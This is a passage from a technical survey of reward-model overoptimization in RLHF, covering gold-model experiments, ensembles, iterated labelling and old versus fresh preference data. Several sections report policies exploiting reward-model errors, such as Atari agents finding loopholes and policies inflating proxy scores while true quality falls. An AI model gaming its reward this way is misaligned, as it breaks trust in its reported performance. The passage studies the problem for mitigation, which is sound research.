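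This removes the misspecification that comes from using single scores, but it doesn't remove the need for coverage, and the paper's method keeps a KL penalty partly for cases where the model is more accurate near a reference policy. A more flexible model may also learn less from the same data. In the example of short and long answers, only 10 of the 1,000 pairs directly compare two long ones. A reward model can also learn about long answers from the 180 mixed pairs, because it gives each response one score. A preference model without that constraint is less likely to apply that information to pairs of long answers. The paper's experiments don't establish which approach handles drift better, since the researchers say they did not design them to show that either is superior.

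### Whether fresh samples restore coverage

Collecting labels on the current policy's responses trains the reward model on the kind of responses it will score next. This corrects overrated responses quickly. If the policy writes a bad response 69% of the time, about nine in ten new pairs will include it, and annotators will mark it down.

Underrated responses are harder to correct for, because the policy learns to avoid them and annotators stop seeing them. Suppose the unusual response is excellent, with a true reward of 1, but the reward model gives it −1. Training with β = 0.1 then lowers its probability from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 220 million.

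*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) calls this reliance on the policy's own randomness passive exploration. It cites a result by Xie and colleagues (2024) that the number of samples passive exploration needs can grow exponentially with 1/β. The standard remedy, optimism, gives uncertain responses a bonus so that the policy tries them and annotators can judge them. When new labels are available, VPO reverses the sign of its extra term and favours reward models that predict more improvement over the baseline.

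Chen and colleagues present a guarantee for this version, assuming that the true reward is a linear function of d known features. Over T rounds, total regret is at most of the order of

exp(2r + r/β) · √(κdT),

apart from logarithmic factors. Here r limits the size of the reward parameters, and κ is the largest ratio of the baseline's probabilities to the reference policy's. Average regret per round falls towards zero, but with r = 1 and β = 0.1 the exponential factor is about 160,000. They also describe a refinement by Li and Yan (2025) that avoids this factor. It uses the current policy as the baseline in each round, and takes one response from the current policy and one from the previous one. Total regret then grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)), slightly faster than √T. However, the result is for a simplified problem with a fixed list of possible responses, and its other factors presumably include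 the length of that list, which would be enormous for language.

Li and colleagues dispute that earlier bonuses, including Cen and colleagues', work at all. They prove that, under a KL penalty, training with such a bonus leads to the same policies as training without it. The disagreement seems to depend on whether the bonus includes a baseline. Without one, adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt increases the bonus but doesn't change the predicted choices or the policy. The version that Chen and colleagues describe subtracts the baseline's average score, which cancels the constant, so the proof doesn't appear to cover it. Li and colleagues' own bonus favours responses that the reference model rarely writes. In their experiments, it produced more of these responses and generally led to better models than passive exploration.

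In TREC-8, human searchers found relevant documents that the automatic runs had missed. Adding human-written answers to a preference dataset could similarly let annotators judge good answers that the policy is unlikely to write.

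## Experiments with a simulated annotator

Theory explains why a reward model can fail once the policy drifts, but gives little idea of how soon this happens in practice. Measuring this with human annotators would mean paying for new labels at every stage of training, so many researchers use a simulated annotator instead. A large reward model, called the gold model, labels pairs of responses from the initial policy. A smaller reward model, the proxy, learns from these labels, and the policy trains against the proxy. Researchers define true quality as the gold model's score, which is easy to compute, so they can track it throughout training.

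### How gold scores rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced this design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their gold model was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one the gold model scored higher as preferred.

They optimized against the proxies with best-of-n sampling and proximal policy optimization (PPO). Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the policy and selects the one with the highest proxy score. The policy stays the same, but the selected responses follow a new distribution, whose KL divergence from the original is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 for n = 1,000. They ran PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, mostly without a KL penalty.

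Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and let the initial policy have a gold score of zero. The gold score then followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β · log d).

α determines how fast the score rises at first, and β determines how strongly further optimization counteracts that rise. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). If α is 1 and β is 0.2, for example, best-of-n sampling peaks at d = 2.5, which is a divergence of 6.25, or choosing from about 1,400 responses. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted when they then ran an experiment up to n = 60,000.

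Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score rose for longer. More labels also helped, although proxies of every size were barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Quadrupling the amount of data improved the gold score substantially, but repeating the same data four times made no difference. A larger policy gained less from training, since it was better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

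The fall in the gold score is the most informative part of these curves. Suppose that the proxy score is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. The share of each extra point of proxy score that is real is then

Var(true reward) / [Var(true reward) + Var(noise)].

If the variances are equal, half of every extra point of proxy score is real improvement. The proxy exaggerates the gain, but noise of this kind can't make true quality fall. Gao and colleagues think the main cause of the observed fall is that the policy's responses become unlike those in the proxy's training data, although errors with a different distribution could also contribute. Their example is a proxy that overrates long answers, much like the straight-line reward model in the earlier length example.

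The KL penalty worked like stopping training early. With the penalty, the policy stopped at a smaller divergence and had the same gold score as an unpenalized policy at that divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

They also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to achieve the same improvement. A divergence limit that is safe for one method therefore can't be assumed safe for another.

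### Later work on the curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the reinforcement learning curve to DPO and related methods. These methods have no separate proxy reward model, so the researchers used win rates judged by GPT-4 to measure true quality. The curve fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Overoptimization therefore occurs even without an explicit reward model. Correcting for length did not remove it and may have made it worse.

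Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of dataset size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached with n up to 8,192. This peak grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons.

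For the smallest proxy, the √(log M) formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. But log M explained 99.0%, and did slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy. The experiments are good evidence that the benefit of more labels grows slowly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

Their theory also limits how far it is useful for the policy to drift. If true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the improvement over the initial policy is at most

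σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence and p is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further drift can't raise this ceiling without more labels. With p = 1, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only 24%.

The proof assumes that labels give no information about responses nobody compared, so the best estimate for any unlabelled response is the average. Real reward models do generalize to such responses, so the ceiling isn't a strict limit for them. The experiments used only best-of-n sampling and a similar reweighting of samples, without training a policy. The extra comparisons covered new prompts but always used the same model's responses, so the slow growth applies to adding more labels of the same kind.

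### A frozen reward in Atari games

An earlier experiment showed how badly a fixed reward model can fail. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play nine video games without access to the score. A reward model learned from comparisons between clips of play lasting under two seconds. In most experiments, a program that knew the game's score made the comparisons, so this was a forerunner of the gold-model design.

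Normally, the annotator kept labelling new clips as the agent improved. To test the reward models on their own, Ibarz and colleagues froze the final model from a successful run and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agents had a fully trained reward model from the start, which should have made learning easier, but they did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained with continued labelling, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. They found loopholes in the reward model, and their predicted reward rose sharply while their real scores collapsed.

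These reward models were trained on up to 6,800 labels collected throughout an earlier agent's training, including its successful play. The labels covered what that agent had done, but a new agent could take a different route and find errors in the reward model that the first never encountered. A developer who reuses an old reward model on a new policy could run into the same problem, even if the old policy reached a similar level of skill.

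When labelling continued, the problem never persisted. An agent that began to exploit a loophole produced clips of itself doing so, and the annotator marked them down. Performance sometimes dipped before this happened, especially when the labels were noisy.

### Off-policy correction put to the test

Ackermann and colleagues tried to get some of this benefit without new labels. Their method trains the policy for a while, retrains the reward model on the old pairs with importance weights, and then continues training the policy.

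The first experiment used a toy problem in which each response is a point on a plane and the true reward is a bumpy surface. The reward model was a network with only four hidden units, too small to represent the whole surface, which is the misspecified case from the theory. It ranked pairs of points from the initial policy accurately, but its accuracy fell quickly as the policy moved, and the true reward rose and then declined. When the reward model was retrained on data with the full weights, the policy came close to the best possible result in three rounds.

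For language models, they report win rates instead of reward-model accuracy. An 8-billion-parameter gold model labelled about 278,000 pairs and later judged the trained policies against the reference answers in each dataset. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and answering short chat requests. They trained the 6.9-billion-parameter model with GRPO, a relative of PPO, and the others with PPO.

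| Policy and task | No retraining | Reward model retrained once | Retrained twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The method improved every model, though much less on chat than on summaries. The first row averages three runs, and the others come from one run each. The largest gain, for Pythia 2.8B, is probably due in part to a weak baseline, since PPO did worse on that model than DPO, which reached 64.8%.

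The flattening exponent of 0.001 mentioned earlier makes it less clear that importance weighting caused these gains. Ackermann and colleagues also replaced the old policy's probability in the denominator with a mixture of 90% old policy and 10% current policy, which caps each weight at 10 before flattening and at 10^0.001, or about 1.002, afterward. A pair that the current policy is 10²¹ times less likely to write than the old one still counts about 95% as much as a pair that is equally likely under both. The retrained reward model was therefore trained on almost the same data as the original, with almost the same emphasis.

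After each stage, the method also resets part of the training state and measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the initial one. The second change lets the policy move further from where it began. Ackermann and colleagues tested each change on its own, in a single run with Pythia 1B on summaries.

| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the training state reset | 60.0% |
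| PPO with the new KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, reward model retrained once | 68.6% |
| Full method, retrained twice | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference alone gained 7.9 points, which is 88% of the full method's gain with one retraining and 65% with two. Retraining the reward models therefore added at most 4.2 points, and this may not be a real difference. In a separate test on a close variant of Pythia 1B, Ackermann and colleagues tried four flattening exponents from 0.001 to 0.03. The win rates were 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, with no visible trend. If weighting drove the improvement, one would expect some pattern as the weights became less flat. The win rates also varied by 4.3 points across the four exponents, about as much as the most that retraining could have added.

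Even if those points are real, weighting may not explain them. A reward model retrained on the same pairs starts from a different random state and makes somewhat different mistakes, so a policy that has learned to exploit the first model's mistakes may lose that advantage. The experiment lacks a control run that retrains the reward model with equal weights and keeps everything else the same.

Ackermann and colleagues tested whether PPO with a weaker KL penalty could match their full method. Tuning the penalty's strength improved PPO, but it still performed worse. They also repeated the summarization experiment with GPT-4.1 nano as the annotator and judge, and the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. The whole procedure therefore seems useful, even if the weighting itself may add little.

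### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

If separately trained reward models make different mistakes, a developer can use several at once. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five proxies on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores in three ways. One was the mean. Another was the lowest of the five scores, called worst-case optimization. The last was uncertainty-weighted optimization,

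score = mean − λ · variance,

which penalizes responses on which the models disagree.

Suppose four models score an unusual response at 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, while the fifth wrongly scores it at 3.2. All five score an ordinary response at 0.7.

| Combined score | Unusual response | Ordinary response |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Lowest | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Uncertainty-weighted, λ = 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.70 |

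With the mean, one faulty model is enough to make the policy prefer the unusual response. The two pessimistic scores prevent this.

Coste and colleagues simulated annotators' mistakes by flipping 25% of the labels. With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, the pessimistic scores showed no overoptimization with or without flipped labels, while the mean did overoptimize with them. Final gold scores were about 30% higher than with a single proxy when the labels were clean and about 75% higher when they were noisy. Part of this advantage comes from comparing scores at the end of the run, when the gold score with a single proxy may be well past its peak.

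With PPO, pessimistic scoring reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01, which barely lowered performance. With a single proxy, eliminating overoptimization required a penalty 20 times as large, and the final score dropped noticeably.

These results are compatible with Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty resembles early stopping. A large penalty avoids the decline in quality by stopping the policy early, perhaps before it reaches the peak. In Ackermann and colleagues' experiment, letting the policy move further improved it, which suggests that their original penalty had held it short of the peak. The penalty controls how far the policy moves but doesn't make the reward model more accurate on the outputs it moves toward. An ensemble changes the scores, so the policy can move further before quality drops.

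Ensembles work less well when all the members share an error. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles worked better when their members differed from pretraining onwards than when they differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning. Both kinds still left some exploitable errors because their members made similar ones. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a theoretical reason. As an ensemble grows, independent errors cancel out, but a shared bias remains, and training converges on the policy that this bias favours.

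Policy drift is likely to cause shared errors, because the reward models in an ensemble usually learn from the same preference dataset. In the example about length, five straight-line reward models fitted to the old pairs would all make the same wrong prediction about 300-word answers, so the pessimistic scores would include no penalty. Low disagreement among reward models is therefore weak evidence that the data cover a response.

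Pessimism also brings reward modelling closer to the retrieval convention of giving unjudged documents no credit. A new kind of response gets a high score only if every model in the ensemble rates it highly. This protects against overrated responses but makes it harder for excellent responses of an unfamiliar kind to score well.

### Repeated rounds of labelling

None of these methods adds information about the responses that the policy has started to write. New labels do, and Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate how much it would help to collect them periodically. If a policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the predicted gold score rises by

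β · d · log k.

The curve's peak then becomes k times as high and lies k times as far away. This assumes that every round is as productive as the first, and they did not expect it to hold for large k.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated four rounds of RLHF in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, a gold model labelled pairs of the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions, and the researchers then trained a new proxy. In the first round, the gold score turned negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at high divergences, though a gap between proxy and gold scores remained. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, so the gains faded sooner than the simple estimate implies.

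Wolf and colleagues found that training on all the accumulated pairs worked better than training on only the newest pairs or on a mix of old and new pairs the same size as one round's data. Much of this advantage may come from quantity, since by the fourth round the full dataset was four times as large as one round's data. The advantage may also be larger here than it would be elsewhere, because 1,000 comparisons is below the level at which Gao and colleagues' proxies began to work well.

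The comparison between the newest pairs and the mixed sample is more useful for judging old data because the two datasets are the same size. The mixed sample did slightly better, even though most of its pairs came from earlier policies. This result probably depends on the policy restarting from the initial supervised model every round, which took it back through the region that the first labels covered. Old pairs may be less useful to a developer who always continues from the latest policy.

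More seriously, when each round continued from the latest policy, a policy that had overoptimized in an early round often failed to recover, even with a better reward model. Its responses had become less varied, so further training had fewer different responses to learn from, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Starting each round partway between the previous starting point and the trained policy worked better, but not for policies that had severely overoptimized.

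Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that repeated rounds can make the problem worse. The policy's responses become the reward model's next training data, so the policy influences how it will be scored later, but standard training ignores this influence. In what they call alignment collapse, the policy exploits the reward model's errors, and retraining on the resulting responses reinforces those errors.

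Their remedy adds a correction to the reward. In a simplified setting where the reward model learns from true scores instead of comparisons, the correction for a response is

−(r − U) · ‖∇r‖²,

where r is the predicted reward, U is the true one and ‖∇r‖² measures how strongly training on this response would change its own score. Overrated responses are penalized and underrated ones get a bonus. Since U is unknown in practice, they also propose an estimate based on how the score changed when the reward model was last retrained. If retraining lowered it, the response was probably overrated.

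In a simulation with a small neural network as the reward model, standard training first approached the best response and then drifted away from it, while training with the true correction reached it. Standard training was most likely to collapse in this way when the reward model was too small to represent the true reward, and using a larger one often improved it substantially. This helps reconcile the result with the Atari experiments, where new labels fixed the loopholes. A flexible reward model can lower one score without changing the others, but when the model is too simple, correcting one error may create another. The simulation also kept only the 50 most recent samples, so the reward model could not learn from older ones as Wolf and colleagues' best proxies did.

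The evidence from language models is more limited. Gauthier and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for 500 steps, with a frozen Llama model as the annotator, and had a third model judge the answers to 817 questions. Excluding ties, the version with access to the annotator's true preferences beat standard training 63.2% of the time, but it also used the annotator to choose among candidate responses, which standard training did not do. The version that a developer could use won 54.6% of the time, with 242 wins, 201 losses and 374 ties. The researchers trained only the last layer of the reward model, which limited its flexibility and so probably made collapse more likely. Beating standard training also does not show that standard training had collapsed.

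### What a gold model cannot show

The gold model in these experiments is usually a reward model trained on a finite preference dataset. As the policy drifts away from the proxy's training data, it may also drift away from the gold model's. If it does, both scores are extrapolations, and the gold score is only a better-informed estimate than the proxy score.

The gold model and the proxy may also make the same mistakes. Gao and colleagues built their gold model and proxies on GPT-3, and they list correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not transfer to real settings. If both models overrate long answers, a policy that writes longer and longer answers will appear to improve. The gold score would then peak later than human approval, and the experiment would underestimate the damage. The experiment could instead overestimate the damage if people liked a new kind of response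 that the gold model undervalued. The leave-out test also misses shared errors when every system in a retrieval pool works alike. Experiments that agree can also be less independent than they look, since Coste and colleagues and Wolf and colleagues used the same 7-billion-parameter gold model.

A gold model also labels more consistently than a group of people. It gives each response a single fixed score, so its preferences never form a cycle or change over time. Flipping a quarter of the labels at random imitates disagreement, but people's mistakes often follow a pattern, such as preferring answers that only look correct. Gao and colleagues note that their experiments don't model this gap between what annotators choose and what people want.

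Overoptimization appeared even though the simulated annotator was perfectly consistent and its preferences never changed. Limited data and an imperfect reward model are therefore enough to cause it, even without inconsistent or outdated human standards.

The Atari experiments give some idea of how simulated and human labels differ, because the games have a score that doesn't come from a learned model. Human labels led to clearly worse play than simulated ones in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, and to better play only in Beamrider. In Montezuma's Revenge, people penalized the character's death, although dying doesn't lower the game's score. They also tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, and some agents learned to repeat those movements without getting anywhere.

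## Old against fresh preference data in training

A developer with an old preference dataset can train the policy directly on the dataset's pairs, as standard DPO does, or fit a reward model to those pairs and use it to score the policy's new responses. Both methods rely on the old labels, and buying new ones costs far more. Most experiments on "offline" and "online" training compare these two cheaper methods, so they provide more evidence about the effects of old responses than about the effects of old labels.

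### Fresh responses scored with old labels

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, ran one of the cleanest of these comparisons. An 11-billion-parameter gold model relabelled four public datasets: Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, its harmlessness dialogues, and conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. For offline training, a 770-million-parameter policy learned directly from the relabelled pairs. For online training, a preference model of the same size learned from those pairs, then judged pairs of responses that the policy wrote at each step. Both kinds of training used the IPO loss, a variant of DPO's. The researchers tried many settings for offline training and only one for online training, but they did not equalize compute, and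 online training used more.

At a given KL divergence from the starting policy, the online policies generally won more comparisons than the offline ones, as judged by the gold model. Their best results were also better on all four datasets, by a large margin for summaries and helpfulness and a smaller one for harmlessness and Chatbot Arena. Quality eventually declined with both kinds of training. Both used the same labels, so the old labels held enough information to train a better policy than offline training produced.

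Tang and colleagues saved every pair that an online run had generated, along with its label, and trained a new policy on them. Training on the pairs in their original order repeats the online run, because the new policy gets the same data at the same steps. When they shuffled the pairs, the new policy did little better than ordinary offline training, except on Chatbot Arena. It trained on the same examples, but often when it was not yet likely, or no longer likely, to write such responses. Light shuffling did no harm, so the data does not have to match the policy exactly.

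How much shuffling hurt performance also depended on the training method. With a simpler loss that only trains the policy to imitate the better response in each pair, shuffled data worked about as well as online training. With the original loss, increasing the policy to 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap between shuffled and online data on two of three tasks. The gap between online training and the ordinary old dataset closed more slowly as the policy grew.

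Tang and colleagues built a dataset in which the final online policy, a very good one, wrote both responses in each pair and the gold model labelled them. Offline training on this dataset improved the starting policy only slightly. Training worked much better on pairs in which the starting policy had written one of the two responses, so the quality of the responses did not make up for their being unfamiliar to the starting policy. The policies trained offline predicted the old labels with 60–70% accuracy, while the online policies stayed around or below 50% but wrote better responses. A developer who checks a DPO model by its accuracy on the old pairs could therefore choose the worse model.

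*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) varied the age of the responses in much smaller steps. The policy wrote a batch of responses, a reward model fitted to the preference data scored them, and the policy trained on them 64 at a time. With a batch of 64, every update used responses from the current policy, while with a batch of 256, the fourth update used responses written three updates earlier.

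Even this small delay slowed learning when the reward favoured the shortest possible responses, which the starting model rarely wrote, but it made little difference when the reward favoured responses of average length. The effect was largest when the researchers shortened 95% of the responses in the preference data, so that the data no longer resembled what the starting model wrote. So fresh responses matter most when training must move the policy far from where it started. On AlpacaFarm, a more realistic set of instructions with a gold model as annotator, fresher responses again led to higher gold scores for both algorithms tested.

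PPO did about as well when it made eight updates on each batch of responses as when it made one, because responses whose probability has changed too much have little effect on its updates. *Faster, More Efficient RLHF through Off-Policy Asynchronous Learning* relies on a similar tolerance for old responses to save time, by having the policy learn from earlier responses while it generates new ones. But these responses are only slightly out of date and come from the same training run, whereas a public dataset may be years old and contain nothing that the policy or any of its predecessors wrote.

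Other results from 2024 also favoured fresh data, but with less careful controls. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) found that PPO beat DPO in every test, from dialogue to programming. PPO trains on fresh responses, but it differs from DPO in other ways, and much of their work went into tuning it. Their experiments with DPO alone are more relevant. On SafeRLHF, a public dataset with labels for helpfulness and safety, DPO improved when they reduced the mismatch between the model's responses and those in the dataset. In another experiment, an AI annotator labelled fresh pairs of responses throughout training. Human evaluators preferred the results to those of offline training about 66% of the time, averaged over DPO and two similar methods.

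### When another model's responses work as well or better

Developers still train models on public datasets of old responses from other models, which suggests that these responses remain useful. UltraFeedback, released in 2023, contains responses from models ranging from open ones with 7 billion parameters to GPT-4, which also supplied the labels. The developers of Zephyr, a chat model based on Mistral 7B, trained it on about 61,000 pairs from this dataset, and researchers still use those pairs to train newer models. When Tajwar and colleagues trained a Mistral model on UltraFeedback with DPO, its gold score rose considerably. The probability of the preferred responses also rose, although DPO often lowers it. The team thinks this happened because the two responses in a pair often came from models of very different ability.

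Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, provide a more systematic test. They trained two models, Llama 8B and Mistral 7B, on UltraFeedback and on Magpie-Air, a set of 98,000 pairs written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which was stronger than either model at the start. They compared three sources of training pairs:

- the responses already in the dataset;
- the best and worst of six responses that the model itself had written before training;
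- two of those six responses chosen at random.

They tried each source with and without first fine-tuning the model to imitate the dataset's preferred responses, which gave six settings. They call the model's own responses "off-policy" because the policy moves away from them during training, but other researchers would often call them on-policy because they match the policy at the start. ArmoRM, a public reward model, labelled the pairs of these responses and scored the final models. The table shows the scores for DPO.

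| Training data | Llama, Magpie-Air | Mistral, Magpie-Air | Llama, UltraFeedback | Mistral, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.1519 | 0.1598 | 0.1293 | 0.1349 |
| Dataset responses | 0.1903 | 0.1783 | 0.1452 | 0.1381 |
| Own responses, best and worst | 0.1761 | 0.1820 | 0.1491 | 0.1484 |
| Own responses, random pair | 0.1804 | 0.1810 | 0.1485 | 0.1458 |
| Imitation, then dataset responses | 0.1943 | 0.1901 | 0.1443 | 0.1417 |
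| Imitation, then own, best and worst | 0.1904 | 0.1891 | 0.1452 | 0.1480 |
| Imitation, then own, random pair | 0.1907 | 0.1883 | 0.1436 | 0.1454 |

On Magpie-Air, the best result for both models came from another model's responses. Matrenok and colleagues tested DPO and three other training methods on the two models, giving eight cases per dataset. The dataset's responses gave the best result in seven of the eight cases on Magpie-Air, while the model's own responses gave the best result in seven of the eight on UltraFeedback. The difference is probably due to the quality of the datasets' responses, since training the models only to imitate UltraFeedback's preferred responses made both worse, while imitating Magpie-Air's made both better.

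Even the unfavourable results show that UltraFeedback had some value. Its responses gave Llama 80% of the improvement that Llama's own responses did. For Mistral, the figure was 24%, or 50% when imitation training came first. Part of the remaining difference may come from the labels, because ArmoRM both labelled the models' own responses and judged the results, whereas GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback's pairs. The Magpie-Air comparison avoids this problem because ArmoRM labelled all the pairs. The small differences in the table are less certain than they look, since each score comes from a single training run, the best of nine combinations of settings.

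For Llama on Magpie-Air, random pairs worked better than best-and-worst pairs, although one would expect DPO to learn more from best-and-worst pairs because they have the clearest contrast. After a correction for response length, random pairs did better in all four comparisons on Magpie-Air and in none on UltraFeedback. Matrenok and colleagues note the result without explaining it. One possibility is that the best and worst of six responses often differ in superficial ways, such as length, and the policy learns those differences along with the useful ones. Whatever the cause, generating pairs from the current model does not guarantee good pairs.

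The strength of the KL penalty also affected which data worked best. Matrenok and colleagues found that, for their training method, the model's own responses worked better with a strong penalty (β = 0.1) and the dataset's responses with a weak one (β = 0.003). The weak penalty with Magpie-Air's strong responses gave the best result. They warn that this combination suits the narrow, single-task tuning in research papers but would be unstable in large-scale training on many tasks. Published comparisons may therefore overstate how useful data from other models would be to a company building a general assistant.

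Two other 2025 papers suggest that whether fresh pairs work better depends on how much training the policy has already had. *InCo-DPO* (2025) compared a model's own pairs with pairs from the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, again using ArmoRM to choose the best and worst responses. For a Mistral 7B model that had received only basic fine-tuning, Qwen's pairs led to a significantly higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers with GPT-4's. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which their developers had already trained extensively, the models' own pairs worked better. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) reports that fresh pairs were three times as effective as a fixed dataset for Llama 3 but only 0.4 times as effective for Zephyr. It proposes that models benefit from varied data early in alignment, when they are still acquiring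 preferences, and from high-quality data later.

These results seem to conflict with those of Tang and colleagues, whose policy learned little from a stronger policy's pairs. Part of the explanation may be that both responses in each pair came from the same strong policy, and Tang's policy was not trained to imitate it first. In the experiments of Matrenok and colleagues, imitation before DPO raised Mistral's score with Magpie-Air's responses from 0.1783 to 0.1901. Imitation moves the policy towards the data, so the pairs are less off-policy when DPO begins, but this helps only if the responses are worth imitating.

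That condition becomes harder to meet as a dataset ages. A strong model's responses from 2023 may be no better than what an ordinary model writes today, and a policy that already does better has little to gain from imitating them. *CroCo* (2026) compared training EuroLLM-9B on its own responses with training it on responses from a weaker source, a 3-billion-parameter Aya model. With its own data, EuroLLM improved in 10 of 14 settings. With Aya's data, it gained at most 1.7 points over the starting model and often gained nothing or lost slightly. The paper attributes the difference to the data's source rather than its quality. But Aya is a third of EuroLLM's size, so the experiment leaves open whether a stronger source would have done better.

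The benefit of fresh pairs also depends on the task. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) kept the algorithm fixed, varied only the source of the pairs, and found that fresh pairs helped mainly on tasks with right and wrong answers, such as mathematics. They had no advantage on open-ended tasks such as creative writing, which fits the small gap that Tang and colleagues found on Chatbot Arena. A random mixture of fresh and off-policy pairs beat either alone by an average of 6% on AlpacaEval 2.

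Mixing may work because fresh and existing data have different strengths. According to the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), fresh pairs expose ranking errors that a fixed dataset can miss, but they are limited to what the policy already produces. Responses from other models can show the policy something it would not have written itself. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a way to get some of both benefits without having an annotator judge new responses throughout training. The method generates one batch of pairs from the current model before training starts and adds it to an existing dataset.

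### Human labels on old and fresh responses

All of these comparisons except SafeRLHF's relied mainly on machine-made labels. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* reports a rare test of human-labeled data, on a 7-billion-parameter model the researchers had built themselves. They trained it with DPO on three datasets, then had people compare each trained model with the starting model on ten types of task.

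| Training pairs | Number of pairs | Comparisons won against the starting model | Task types that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing dataset, mostly unlike the model's own responses | about 200,000 | 57% | Some |
| Existing and public pairs, filtered to resemble the model's own responses | about 380,000 | 64% | 2 of 10 |
| Fresh pairs from the model itself | about 11,000 | 64% | None |

The fresh pairs matched the filtered set with one thirty-fifth as many examples and did less damage. But the fresh pairs also had better labels. Three people judged each one, and the researchers kept only those on which all three agreed, while many pairs in the filtered set came from Nectar, a public dataset labelled by a language model. For the fresh pairs, the researchers also chose the two most different responses to each prompt. The number of passes over the data and the learning rates varied too.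 The result therefore shows that a small, carefully made set of fresh pairs can match a much larger old one, but not how much of its efficiency came from freshness.

The filter is useful even if fresh pairs are better, because it costs almost nothing. It uses perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log p(token)),

where the sum runs over the text's n tokens and p is the probability the model gives each one. If the model gives every token a probability of 25%, the perplexity is 4. The researchers generated responses with the current model, found the perplexity that 95% of them stayed below for each type of task, and kept an old pair only if both of its responses were below that limit.

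This filter resembles a crude form of importance weighting in which every pair counts fully or not at all. Unlike full importance weighting, it uses only the current model's probabilities, so it works even when nobody knows which model wrote a response. However, bland text from another model can pass easily, and an excellent but unusual response may fail. Like importance weighting, the filter cannot supply responses that the old data lack.

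The same researchers had more success with old responses when the fault they wanted to correct was simple. They searched their archive for responses in which their models had repeated long passages, and paired them with responses free of repetition. No one had to label these pairs, since a program can detect repetition. Training the 7-billion-parameter model on the roughly 7,000 pairs left after filtering reduced the share of its responses with repeated passages from 11.7% to 3.55% on prompts that tended to cause the problem. The share of responses that repeated themselves endlessly fell from 2.19% to 0.42%. The current model still made the same mistake as its predecessors, and it was clear which response in each pair was better.

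### What developers report about repeated labelling

Developers who can afford new human labels have collected them repeatedly since the early work on RLHF. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues compared collecting labels continuously while the policy trained with labelling only the original model's responses. They needed continuous collection for their best results on summarization, but it was hard to run because the labelling and training systems had to work at the same time. The researchers also had little chance to notice poor labels before the reward model learned from them. They recommended collecting labels in batches instead, with the reward model frozen while the policy trains.

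Stiennon and colleagues followed this plan a year later. They sent large batches of comparisons to their labellers and retrained the models on all the data collected so far. Their policies became very good at summarizing, but they had no matching policy trained only on the first batch, so the results do not show how much the later batches contributed.

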